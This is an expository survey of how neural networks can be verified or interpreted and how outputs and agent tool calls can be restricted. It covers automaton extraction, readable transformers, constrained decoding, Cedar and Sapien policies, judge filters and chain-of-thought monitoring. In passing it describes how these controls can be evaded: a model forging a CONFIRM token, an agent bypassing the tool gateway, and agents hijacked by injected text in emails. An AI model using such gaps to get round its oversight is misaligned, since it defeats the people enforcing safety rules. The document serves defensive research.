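Researchers have proved properties of some trained networks and worked out how others compute their answers. This can be possible because the network belongs to a class that cannot compute much, because it is small, or because its designers chose a form that people or solvers can read. Nearly all of these networks are small, so the effect of size is easy to confuse with the effects of the other two. Results that depend on low expressive power or a readable form might carry over to larger models, but results that depend on small size will not.

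### Finite automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton with far too many states to list, but after training it may behave like a much smaller one. Researchers began looking for such automata around 1990. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies a network trained on parity, describes a simple procedure. The hidden vector before any input is the starting state. We feed the network each possible symbol, treat each resulting vector as a new state, draw an arrow to it, and repeat with longer inputs. When two inputs lead to vectors we cannot tell apart, we merge their states. If only a few states remain, we have a small automaton, and the network's output at each state shows whether that state accepts.

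According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must arrange its hidden states to match the language's automaton. This is a theoretical reason to expect that extracting an automaton from a trained network will work. Extra training also helps. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) found that the hidden states become more compressed if training continues after the network has learned its language perfectly.

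In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by testing whether the network accepts particular texts. L* also periodically produces a candidate automaton, which must be checked for any text on which it differs from the network. Running the network on one text is easy, but deciding whether it agrees with an automaton on every text is generally intractable, according to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024). Weiss and colleagues therefore compared each automaton with a coarse approximation of the network. When a network had learned a simple language, they generally extracted a small automaton within seconds or tens of seconds, and it agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. In one failed case, the automaton had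 134 states and its accuracy on the training data was close to chance.

With an automaton in hand, we can check the DELETE rule by running the automaton in step with the monitor. Suppose extraction from a small file assistant gives three states, where REQUEST is a user's request to delete a file:

| State | Assistant's next token | On REQUEST | On CONFIRM | On any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
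| idle | WAIT | asked | idle | idle |
| asked | ASK | ready | ready | asked |
| ready | DELETE | idle | idle | idle |

The product automaton tracks a pair of states, one for the assistant and one for the monitor. The monitor needs only the states *waiting* and *confirmed* here, because the assistant breaks the rule exactly when it is in *ready* while the monitor is still in *waiting*. From the starting state (idle, waiting), a REQUEST leads to (asked, waiting). The assistant treats a second REQUEST as a confirmation, so the product moves to (ready, waiting), where the assistant outputs DELETE without a CONFIRM.

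We then run the real network on the same two tokens. If it outputs DELETE, the violation is real. If not, the automaton was wrong, and L* can use this text to correct it. Suppose the corrected automaton stays in *asked* after the second REQUEST. The product can then reach all six of its pairs except (ready, waiting), so the automaton satisfies the rule. This proves that the network does too only if the two agree on every text.

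Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check each draft automaton against the rule immediately, instead of extracting an accurate one first. They trained 30 LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, to imitate random automata with up to 30 states, and tested them against 138 rules:

| Method | Rules found to be broken | Average time | Average length of a violating text |
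|---|---|---|---|
| Try random texts | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 |
| Check each draft automaton | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 |

A short violation often reveals a whole family of them. In the file assistant, for example, any number of other tokens can come between the two REQUESTs. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such a loop for 81 of the 109 violations.

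They also trained seven networks to recognise chains of contact between people, as health workers might when tracing an infection. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but all seven accepted a "chain" of two people who had no recorded contact. Finding these errors took less than half a second on average.

The method is much weaker when it finds no text that breaks the rule. It then compares the automaton with the network on random texts, so a verdict of "satisfied" is only statistical. With the settings in these experiments, the verdict means with 99.95% confidence that fewer than one random text in 2,000 breaks the rule. This guarantee does not cover texts chosen by an attacker.

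Later work has not closed this gap. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method that also handles infinite alphabets, such as numerical measurements. The resulting automaton is guaranteed to cover every recorded run of the network, but it may miss others. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* avoids the problem by aiming for an accurate automaton more than an explanation of the network. It alters the network and its training to make extraction easier. Someone who uses the automaton in place of the network can verify the automaton directly.

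Extraction succeeded on networks that had learned languages with few states. Low expressive power cannot explain this success, because the networks on which extraction fails are just as restricted.

### Transformers that convert to programs

A transformer has no running state to turn into an automaton, but its attention heads resemble lines of a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) uses this resemblance to build transformers that, once trained, convert directly to Python. They keep the information at each position in separate named variables instead of one mixed vector. An attention head either finds a position that matches a rule and copies a variable from it, or adds up values from all matching positions. The feed-forward parts are lookup tables. Each component starts as a blend of many possible rules, and training gradually narrows it to one.

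Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, audited such models on nine small tasks. Earlier studies had counted correct tokens. Lee and colleagues also counted completely correct answers and searched for counterexamples, either with the solver Z3 or by trying every input. They then changed the training data, and sometimes the models, to fix the errors they found. The results for six of the tasks were:

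| Task | Correct tokens at first | Correct answers at first | Correct answers after changes | Counterexample after changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% | None up to 7 symbols |
| Sort | 100% | 100% | 100% | None up to 6 symbols |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
| Add | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
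| Add, with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

The first counting program had a perfect test score, but it answered "six" when the input was seven copies of 4. The cause was visible in the code. The program counted to seven correctly, but "seven" was missing from its list of possible outputs because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models. All five gave the right answer on each of the 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven symbols.

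The readable form helped reveal the mistake, but the small number of inputs made the proof possible. The solver took about 100 minutes to check a related program on inputs of six symbols and a start marker. With one more symbol, it had not finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on every input instead.

The frequency-ranking programs are only partly readable. They contain over 2,000 lines of Python and 96 learned attention and lookup components, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but could not recover the full algorithm. Forcing a model to settle on definite rules can also make it much less accurate. At one point in training, an addition model whose components were still blends of rules gave completely correct answers 90.50% of the time, but the program extracted from it at that point did so only 14.16% of the time.

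Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from ordinary transformers. They first simplify layer normalisation and rewrite the model as a program in D-RASP, a language whose variables refer to tokens and positions. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a text, this program has 16,201,616 lines. They then remove as much of the program as they can while it still gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs. In this example, three lines remain, which average the tokens seen so far to get each character's share of the text and pick the character with the largest share.

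Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on texts of up to 50 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 150. Some models handled the longer texts on eight algorithmic tasks, and programs could be extracted from those models on all eight. For formal languages, extraction from models that handled the longer texts succeeded on 9 of 14. It failed for models that did not handle the longer texts. All the models were transformers of similar size, so neither size nor architecture explains the difference. The successful models had apparently learned a simple method. But a program that matches a model on 90% of inputs cannot support a proof about the model's behavior on the other 10%.

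A language can be readable even if no algorithm can verify its programs in general. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP without position information, with rounded arithmetic and a condition on the weights, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. People can easily follow many C-RASP programs, but no algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any input (the emptiness problem).

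*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (Hara and Watanabe, 2026) contains the broadest proofs of any work in this section, though its networks read family trees and graphs instead of sequences. Each circuit has up to 12 hidden nodes. It can test whether an object is related to another that has some property, and count such related objects up to a limit.

To verify a circuit, the program divides all possible inputs into logical cases and calculates an interval that must contain the circuit's output in each case. For the circuit that determines whether someone has a father, the output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if they have none, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 if they have one. The sign of the output therefore always gives the right answer, however large the family tree. A final step checks that the extracted formula is equivalent to the intended one.

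A verification procedure proved 96 of 140 trained circuits correct on inputs of every size, assuming exact arithmetic, including at least one circuit for each of the 14 tasks. Test scores were a poor guide to whether a circuit could be proved correct. For the relation "is a sister of", six of ten circuits made no errors in testing, but the procedure could prove only one correct.

Low expressive power helped here because, as in positive C-RASP, counts stop mattering beyond a limit, so finitely many cases cover inputs of every size. Hara and Watanabe also chose a set of logical formulas for which equivalence is decidable and used circuits small enough for their program to go through all the cases.

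### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict the number of connections instead of the operations. They train models on Python code, and after each training step they keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They keep fewer weights as training goes on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

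To find the part of a model that performs a task, researchers switched off as many components as they could while keeping the error on the task low. They switched off each component by fixing it at its average value. They did this for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

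One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, closes a string with the matching quotation mark. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The complete model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

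A researcher needed about a day to read one circuit. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two, so that changing a readable component produces a matching change in the ordinary model.

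Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have a describable purpose, without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short Python rule describing those places. A weight passed if its rule also predicted where the weight mattered in new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description.

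These models succeed mainly because of their readable form. When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to read. The wider model is strictly more expressive, so low expressive power cannot be the reason. Their tests cover only sampled inputs for each task, so they do not prove how the model behaves on every input. Someone might find a circuit that waits for CONFIRM, while weights outside it still produce DELETE on some unusual text.

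### Logic gates and binary weights

Some networks are easier for a solver to check than for a person to read. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, replace neurons with logic gates. Each gate computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits from the previous layer. The wiring is random and fixed, so training only chooses each gate's function. Each class has its own block of output bits, and the network predicts the class whose block has the most 1s.

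A SAT solver, which looks for a way to make a logical formula true, can work on such a network directly. For a NAND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *c*, the formula needs just three conditions:

(*a* or *c*) and (*b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or not *c*)

Kresse and colleagues used this to check fairness in networks that predict outcomes such as income or credit risk. Their formula contains two copies of the network, whose inputs describe two people who differ only in, say, ethnicity. It is satisfied when the network's confidence about one person is above a chosen threshold and it puts the other in a different class. If the solver shows that nothing satisfies the formula, then for every possible such pair, the network puts both people in the same class whenever its confidence about either is above the threshold. Kresse and colleagues repeated the check to find the lowest threshold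 for which this holds.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, and the data had 7 to 16 features per person. Kresse and colleagues describe the accuracy as competitive. The solver finished within eight hours for every network except the German Credit models with more than 100 gates per layer.

With three layers of two-input gates, each output bit of these networks can depend on at most eight input bits. Even so, the solver sometimes could not handle networks with a few hundred gates.

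Binarised networks keep the usual layers but limit weights, and sometimes the neurons' outputs, to −1 and 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes three that recognise traffic signs, with about 0.9 to 1.8 million weights each. The only one with no real-valued weights recognised 81.54% of German signs, while the other two recognised 96.45% and 95.28%. The fully binary one also received smaller images, so binary weights may not explain the whole loss. For three images per network, a tool must show that no small change to the pixels alters the answer, which is a much narrower property than Kresse and colleagues' fairness rule.

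### Short proofs about small transformers

Understanding how a model works can make a proof shorter. Suppose a transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Running it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, would prove how accurate it is. But if we know the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it, we can look for a shorter proof. For each of the 64² pairs of numbers, or 4,096, we calculate how much more attention the model gives the larger one. We then work out the largest error that any remaining attention to the smaller numbers could cause.

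Gross and colleagues developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward part on the same kind of task. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method: researchers turn their explanation of the model into a verifier program, which reads the weights and calculates a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher bound or a faster proof, so the method also tests whether the explanation is right.

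The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation did not cover. The verifier must assume that every unexplained deviation does the greatest possible harm, and these worst cases add up even if the deviations mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing these strict bounds with estimates for typical cases, but the results would no longer be proofs. The successes depended on a very small model and a simple architecture.

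Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, verified a transformer that plans how to manufacture a part, generating one token at a time. It has four layers, 64-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. For each input, their program builds a tree of possible outputs by following every next token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It abandons very unlikely paths and adds up the probability of everything it leaves out. If explored outputs that break a rule have a total probability of 0.1%, and unexplored outputs have a total of 0.4%, the true probability of a violation is between 0.1% and 0.5%.

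A model that samples tokens needs this kind of guarantee for the DELETE rule. The guarantee also reveals risks that a test score can hide. One version of the planner was right on every test example when it always chose the most likely token, but when it sampled tokens instead, over 9% of the probability fell on other outputs.

Spieker and colleagues could check their model thoroughly without restricting its form or changing its training, because the task has only 7,840 possible inputs and a well-trained planner spreads its probability over few outputs. A chatbot has far too many possible input texts to build a separate tree for each.

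### The reach of general verifiers

General verifiers try to prove that an ordinary trained network has some property for every input in a region. Most work with bounds. Suppose *x* is between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that ReLU(*x*) − *x* is never negative. ReLU(*x*) is between 0 and 1, so simple bounds only show that the difference is between −1 and 2. We therefore split the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, ReLU(*x*) equals *x* and the difference is 0. If *x* is negative, ReLU(*x*) is 0 and the difference is positive. Modern tools use tighter bounds and run on graphics processors, but they still have to split many problems, and each split can double the number of cases.

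VNN-COMP compares such tools every year. The July 2026 competition had 13 entries, and α,β-CROWN won. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties to be verified for it range from changes to a single pixel to slight changes to all 150,528 input values. Each property concerns only the neighbourhood of one image, so verifying some of them does not verify the network for all images.

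Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies computed values together and softmax, unlike ReLU, is not piecewise linear. The competition's transformer benchmark consists of two image classifiers, with two and three layers. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, keeping the models shallow and narrow and replacing layer normalisation with an operation that is easier to verify. The models correctly classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered images. For each of 100 images per model, a tool has 100 seconds to prove that changing every colour value by up to 1/255 cannot change the model's classification. The team removed the easiest cases and those with known counterexamples.

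Rounding is a problem here too, because many tools reason about exact numbers. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules for checking counterexamples because the earlier allowance for rounding could, in principle, make both "proved" and "violated" correct answers to the same problem.

Olmo 3, the open language model that Merrill and colleagues compared with their hybrid, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16. The manufacturing planner has roughly 200,000, judging by its dimensions, so Olmo 3 is about 35,000 times as large. The properties differ even more than the sizes, because the image benchmarks cover small changes to one picture, while the DELETE rule covers every text that fits into the context window. An owner who needs to enforce the rule today can write a small automaton that blocks DELETE until CONFIRM appears, and verify the automaton instead of the model.

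## Restricting what a model may output instead of the model

A small automaton can enforce the DELETE rule on any language model. The model outputs text one token at a time, and the program that runs it can refuse tokens. The network can be as large and expressive as its developers like, because only the automaton has to be simple enough to verify. Developers apply such restrictions when the model picks its next token and when an agent tries to use a tool.

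### Blocking tokens one at a time

The first method is called constrained decoding. Its main use is to make models write valid JSON or code. The program repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The program looks up the current state of an automaton that has read the text so far. It sets the probability of a token to zero if no permitted text could begin that way.
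3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and picks a token.
4. The automaton reads the chosen token and moves to its next state.

Suppose the file assistant's monitor is in the *waiting* state, and the model gives DELETE a probability of 0.7, ASK 0.2 and WAIT 0.1. The program blocks DELETE and rescales the other probabilities, so ASK rises to 2/3 and WAIT to 1/3. After a CONFIRM moves the monitor to *confirmed*, the program blocks nothing. For languages with nested brackets, a grammar replaces the automaton.

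The resulting system never outputs DELETE before a CONFIRM, whatever the input length or the model's weights, even if somebody trained the model to break the rule. This also holds when the program samples tokens at random, because a blocked token has a probability of exactly zero, which softmax alone never produces. The proof depends only on the monitor's three states and the few lines of code that apply the mask.

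The guarantee covers only the rule as written. The rule accepts a CONFIRM from any source, so the model could write CONFIRM itself and then DELETE, unless the monitor reacts only to a CONFIRM in the user's messages. The rule also applies only to the single token DELETE. If the file system would act on the same word spelled with two tokens, DEL and ETE, the monitor has to track that spelling too. The guarantee does not ensure that the assistant deletes the right file, nor does it stop the assistant from overwriting a file with an empty one.

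A JSON object has to be finished, whereas a text that has obeyed the DELETE rule so far can stop anywhere. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a model can keep opening brackets, each of them permitted, until it runs out of tokens. To prevent this, the program marks the automaton's accepting states, then the states that can reach one of these in one step, then in two, and so on. During generation, it blocks any token that would leave too few tokens before the limit to reach an accepting state.

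They tested this on 1,000 problems in which Llama-3.1-8B had to call a function in JSON, sampling with four candidate texts in parallel. Ordinary masking produced valid calls 95.3% of the time, and the version that looks ahead always did. Looking ahead slowed generation by 10%, compared with 8% for ordinary masking. But even the most accurate method they tried called the right function with the right arguments only about 72% of the time.

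### What a strict answer format costs

A mask that leaves no room for reasoning can reduce what a model can compute. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove this in *CRANE* for grammars that allow only finitely many answers. The longest answer has a fixed number of tokens, so the model runs through its layers at most a fixed number of times, however long the input is. At logarithmic precision, the whole computation stays inside TC0.

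Their example is deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one given point to another, with a single yes or no as the only output. This problem is complete for NL, the class of problems a machine can solve with logarithmic memory if it may guess. No fixed-depth model can therefore answer correctly for every graph in this format, unless TC0 equals NL. Likewise, if the grammar allowed the file assistant to reply only with a file's number, the assistant could not keep track of five files whose names a user keeps swapping, unless TC0 equals NC1.

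Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the lost power is restored by a looser grammar that allows reasoning first and requires only that the text end with a valid answer. Fixed-depth models can then simulate any Turing machine through chain of thought and still give the answer in the required format. Their practical method, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces the marker <<, then applies the grammar until the closing >>.

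They tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematical word problems with variables in place of numbers, where the answer is a formula. The table gives the percentage of correct formulas for five of the models:

| Model | No reasoning, no grammar | No reasoning, grammar | Reasoning, no grammar | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
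| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

Across all nine models, CRANE scored 3 to 18 points higher than the grammar alone and 2 to 10 points higher than reasoning without a grammar. The loss under the grammar alone seems to come mostly from leaving out the reasoning, since adding the grammar to models that did not reason first never lowered the score by more than one point (first two columns). Including the reasoning makes the outputs longer. CRANE's averaged 131 to 269 tokens, compared with 17 to 36 for the purely constrained ones.

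CRANE also loses part of the guarantee. Between 88% and 100% of its formulas were valid, depending on the model, and for most models the grammar alone produced a higher share of valid formulas. A likely reason is that the grammar applies only if the model writes the opening marker, and an output limit of 600 tokens can cut a formula short.

On FOLIO, where models translate 203 reasoning problems into logical formulas, all three models tested scored higher with the grammar alone than with free reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% with free reasoning, 39.4% with the grammar and 46.3% with CRANE. The grammar itself allowed reasoning inside comments, and many formulas did not compile without the grammar.

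These experiments do not test the theorem directly, because it concerns inputs of growing length and word problems are short. Banerjee and colleagues also leave open whether a similar limit holds for grammars with infinitely many answers. It does not hold for all such grammars. The DELETE mask permits infinitely many texts and takes away no computing power, because the assistant can write any amount of reasoning before it acts. The network behind the mask therefore remains as hard to verify as before.

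### Guiding a model towards a constraint

Masking can produce valid but strange text. In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) asked for a sentence ending in "in the park". A tool that only blocks tokens let the model write about something else and then attached the phrase to the end.

A mask does not change the relative probabilities of permitted tokens, even when the model would rarely satisfy the constraint after choosing some of them. Suppose the model gives two permitted tokens, A and B, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without a mask, its continuations would satisfy the constraint 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. A mask leaves A at 0.9, but among the unmasked outputs that satisfy the constraint, only 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09), or about 9%, begin with A. Sampling correctly requires multiplying each token's probability by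 the chance that the finished text will satisfy the constraint after that token, then renormalizing. For a transformer, calculating this chance means adding up the probabilities of exponentially many continuations.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance with a hidden Markov model, a much weaker kind of sequence model. It has *h* hidden states. At each step it moves at random from its current state *z* to a new state *z*′, then outputs a token *x* with a probability that depends only on *z*′. They train it on millions of texts written by the language model, so that it imitates that model roughly. If *s* is the state of the automaton that checks the constraint, the chance of success after *t* of *n* tokens is

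Vₜ(*z*, *s*) = Σ P(*z*′ | *z*) · P(*x* | *z*′) · Vₜ₊₁(*z*′, *s*′)

where the sum covers every *z*′ and *x*, and *s*′ is the automaton's next state after *x*. At the end, Vₙ is 1 if *s* is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. The program fills in this table from the last token back to the first. It can do so because everything about the future depends on the pair (*z*, *s*), whereas a transformer's next token can depend on the entire text. The work is proportional to *n* · *m* · *h*², where *m* is the number of the automaton's transitions.

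Zhang and colleagues call the whole system Ctrl-G. Its output always satisfies the constraint, even if the hidden Markov model imitates the language model badly, though a poor imitation makes the text worse. If no continuation can satisfy the constraint after some token, V is 0 for that token whatever the probabilities are, so the program never picks it. The guarantee only requires the hidden Markov model to give some valid continuation a probability above zero.

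In a test of story editing, Ctrl-G combined a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter hidden Markov model. The new text had to contain given phrases, have a given length, or both. Ctrl-G always met these constraints, while GPT-4, which received them as instructions, met them 57% of the time when continuing a story and 36% when filling a gap. On a five-point scale, human raters preferred GPT-4's continuations (4.40 to 4.08) but Ctrl-G's insertions (3.67 to 3.44).

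GPT-4 is old, but newer models still miss constraints of this kind. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, set 500 harder tasks, such as writing a sentence in which at least one of up to 20 keywords appears on both sides of the word "and":

| Method | Constraints satisfied, out of 500 | Average time | Quality, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, instructions only | 306 | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
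| Gemma-4-E2B, instructions only | 227 | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with masking | 500 | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with Ctrl-G | 217 | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with NFA-LM, Sun and Meel's method | 500 | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the quality scores, including those for its own outputs, and the scores cover only outputs that satisfied the constraint. In one masked output, the model repeated the word "end" 46 times before adding the missing keyword near the length limit.

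Ctrl-G broke no constraints in this test, but it ran out of time or memory on more than half of the tasks. It needs a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible next state for each token. For the task with "and", such an automaton needs a separate state for each combination of keywords that may already have appeared, and 20 keywords allow about a million combinations. A nondeterministic automaton can instead start a separate branch for each keyword that might appear twice, so its size grows only in proportion to the number of keywords. NFA-LM works with nondeterministic automata by estimating the chance of success from samples. Sun and Meel can bound the error of this estimate relative to the hidden Markov model's own probability, but nobody has bounded the difference between that probability and the language model's.

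*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) describes a hidden Markov model that a neural network adjusts to the text so far. One can compute exact quantities from this model, such as the probability that a certain word appears later. But the exact probability of DELETE under the hidden Markov model would be only an estimate of its probability under the language model. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to verify a large model through a small one.

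### Checking an agent's tool calls with Cedar

An agent acts by calling tools, such as a function that deletes a file or issues a refund. A program can check each call before carrying it out, whatever text led to the call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this with Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that they kept the language weak so that a tool could answer questions about its policies automatically. A Cedar policy for the file assistant might be:

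```
permit (principal, action == Action::"DeleteFile", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.confirmed };
```

This Cedar policy allows a user (the *principal*) to delete a file that they own, if the application reports that they have confirmed. Cedar refuses every request that no policy permits, and a `forbid` policy overrides any number of `permit` policies. Cutler and colleagues proved both facts in the proof assistant Lean. A policy cannot change any data and has no general loops, so every decision terminates, usually in time proportional to the size of the policies. In the version they describe, a policy can multiply a number by a constant but cannot multiply two variables. The undecidability proof for C-RASP had to build multiplication of two variables out of counts.

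To analyse policies, a compiler translates them into a formula for an SMT solver, a program similar to a SAT solver that also handles numbers and text. To check whether the policies ever allow a deletion without confirmation, the solver searches for an unconfirmed deletion request that they would allow. This is the emptiness problem again, and for Cedar the method is sound, complete and guaranteed to terminate. In Cutler and colleagues' examples, answering a question took 75 milliseconds on average. The solver can also compare two sets of policies, which are equivalent if it finds no request that one allows and the other refuses (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024).

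This helps catch mistakes that people easily overlook. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a policy allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited editions. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis shows that the new version is more permissive.

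Cedar also ignores any policy that causes an error while running, so a `forbid` policy that reads missing data has no effect. A separate validator prevents most such errors by checking policies against a description of the application's data.

AWS made Cedar policies for agents generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call that passes through it. AWS recommends treating the language model as untrusted, since malicious text in an email or web page can take over its behaviour. The value of `context.confirmed` in the policy above must therefore come from the application's own record of what the user did. If it came from the tool call, the model could pass the check by filling in the value itself.

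The solver's proofs are about the policy. If the gateway works correctly, no call the agent makes through it can break that policy. The proofs do not cover scripts or tools that bypass the gateway. They also do not show that the agent uses its permitted calls sensibly, so an agent allowed to issue refunds below $500 can still refund the wrong customer.

Administrators can also describe a policy in English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a similar system, in which critics check the draft and send it back for correction. Cedar's analysis can detect a draft that allows everything or nothing, but it can miss a plausible policy whose meaning is slightly wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example. The requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy only allows amounts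 below 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar has no memory of earlier calls, so the application has to supply `context.confirmed`. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy language that does keep track of earlier calls, with policies written as regular expressions over tool calls. For example, `ask_user . delete_file` allows one deletion, and only after the agent has asked the user. A policy can also require that the deleted file be the one the user named. Before the agent starts a task, a language model writes a policy for it from only the user's request and the tools' documentation. If the request leaves part of the task to another source, such as a to-do list, the policy leaves that part open, and Sapien fills it in from the list once the agent has fetched it. Other text that the agent reads cannot change the policy.

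This flexibility makes Sapien's policies harder to analyze. Their conditions can be arbitrary Python functions, which Sapien evaluates on actual values during the run, so no algorithm can answer every question about a policy in advance. Tiffany and colleagues instead examined whether the policies would let a completely hijacked agent carry out the attacks in two benchmarks. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in one benchmark and 62–85% in the other, which has longer tasks. The remaining attacks used calls that the policies allowed. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it.

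### A judge and a safe default

Masks and gateways are both cases of a general construction that Melo and colleagues propose for any model M that always halts. With J(*i*, *o*) as the judge from their argument about halting, let *d*(*i*) be a default output that the judge accepts for the input *i*. The filtered system F is

F(*i*) = M(*i*) if J(*i*, M(*i*)) is true, and *d*(*i*) otherwise

The judge accepts F's output on every input, because F outputs either M(*i*), which the judge has just accepted, or *d*(*i*), which it accepts by assumption. For the file assistant, the default can always be WAIT.

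The proof is short because it uses only the fact that M halts, so it would also work if M had random weights. The system runs M on one input at a time and checks each output, which avoids the search over all inputs that makes verification hard. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle because nobody has to decide whether M itself is safe.

The difficulty now lies in defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues agree is the main problem in practice. For the DELETE rule, J only has to search for one word. If J had to return true only for medical advice that will not harm the patient, writing it would take at least as much medical knowledge as giving the advice. Developers can train a neural network as the judge, and Melo and colleagues cite Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block harmful outputs, as an example. The proof then shows that the classifier accepted every output, but not that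 every accepted output is harmless. Proving that would require verifying a neural network, which raises the same problems the filter was supposed to avoid.

Writing the default can be difficult too. If the judge only forbids certain outputs, a fixed refusal will usually work. But if it accepts only correct solutions to a puzzle, *d*(*i*) must itself be a correct solution, so whoever writes the default must already be able to solve every puzzle, even if checking a solution is easy. In an emergency, refusing to act may be as harmful as any other output, and then there may be no acceptable default. The proof also places no limit on how often the system falls back on the default, so a filter that returns WAIT every time because its model is useless still satisfies the theorem.

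Finally, the judge checks one output at a time, but an agent's outputs can do harm in combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to delete any temporary file, but no more than ten a day. Each deletion looks acceptable by itself, so the judge's input must include a record of earlier deletions, and every program that can delete files has to add to that record.

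## Limiting depth so that long reasoning must be written out

A fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can compute, but it can also make the model easier to monitor. Each pass through the layers produces one token. If a problem takes more successive steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and people can read them too. Monitoring these results is weaker than formal verification because it doesn't prove anything about what the model will do, but it can be used on the largest language models, which current verifiers are far from able to handle.

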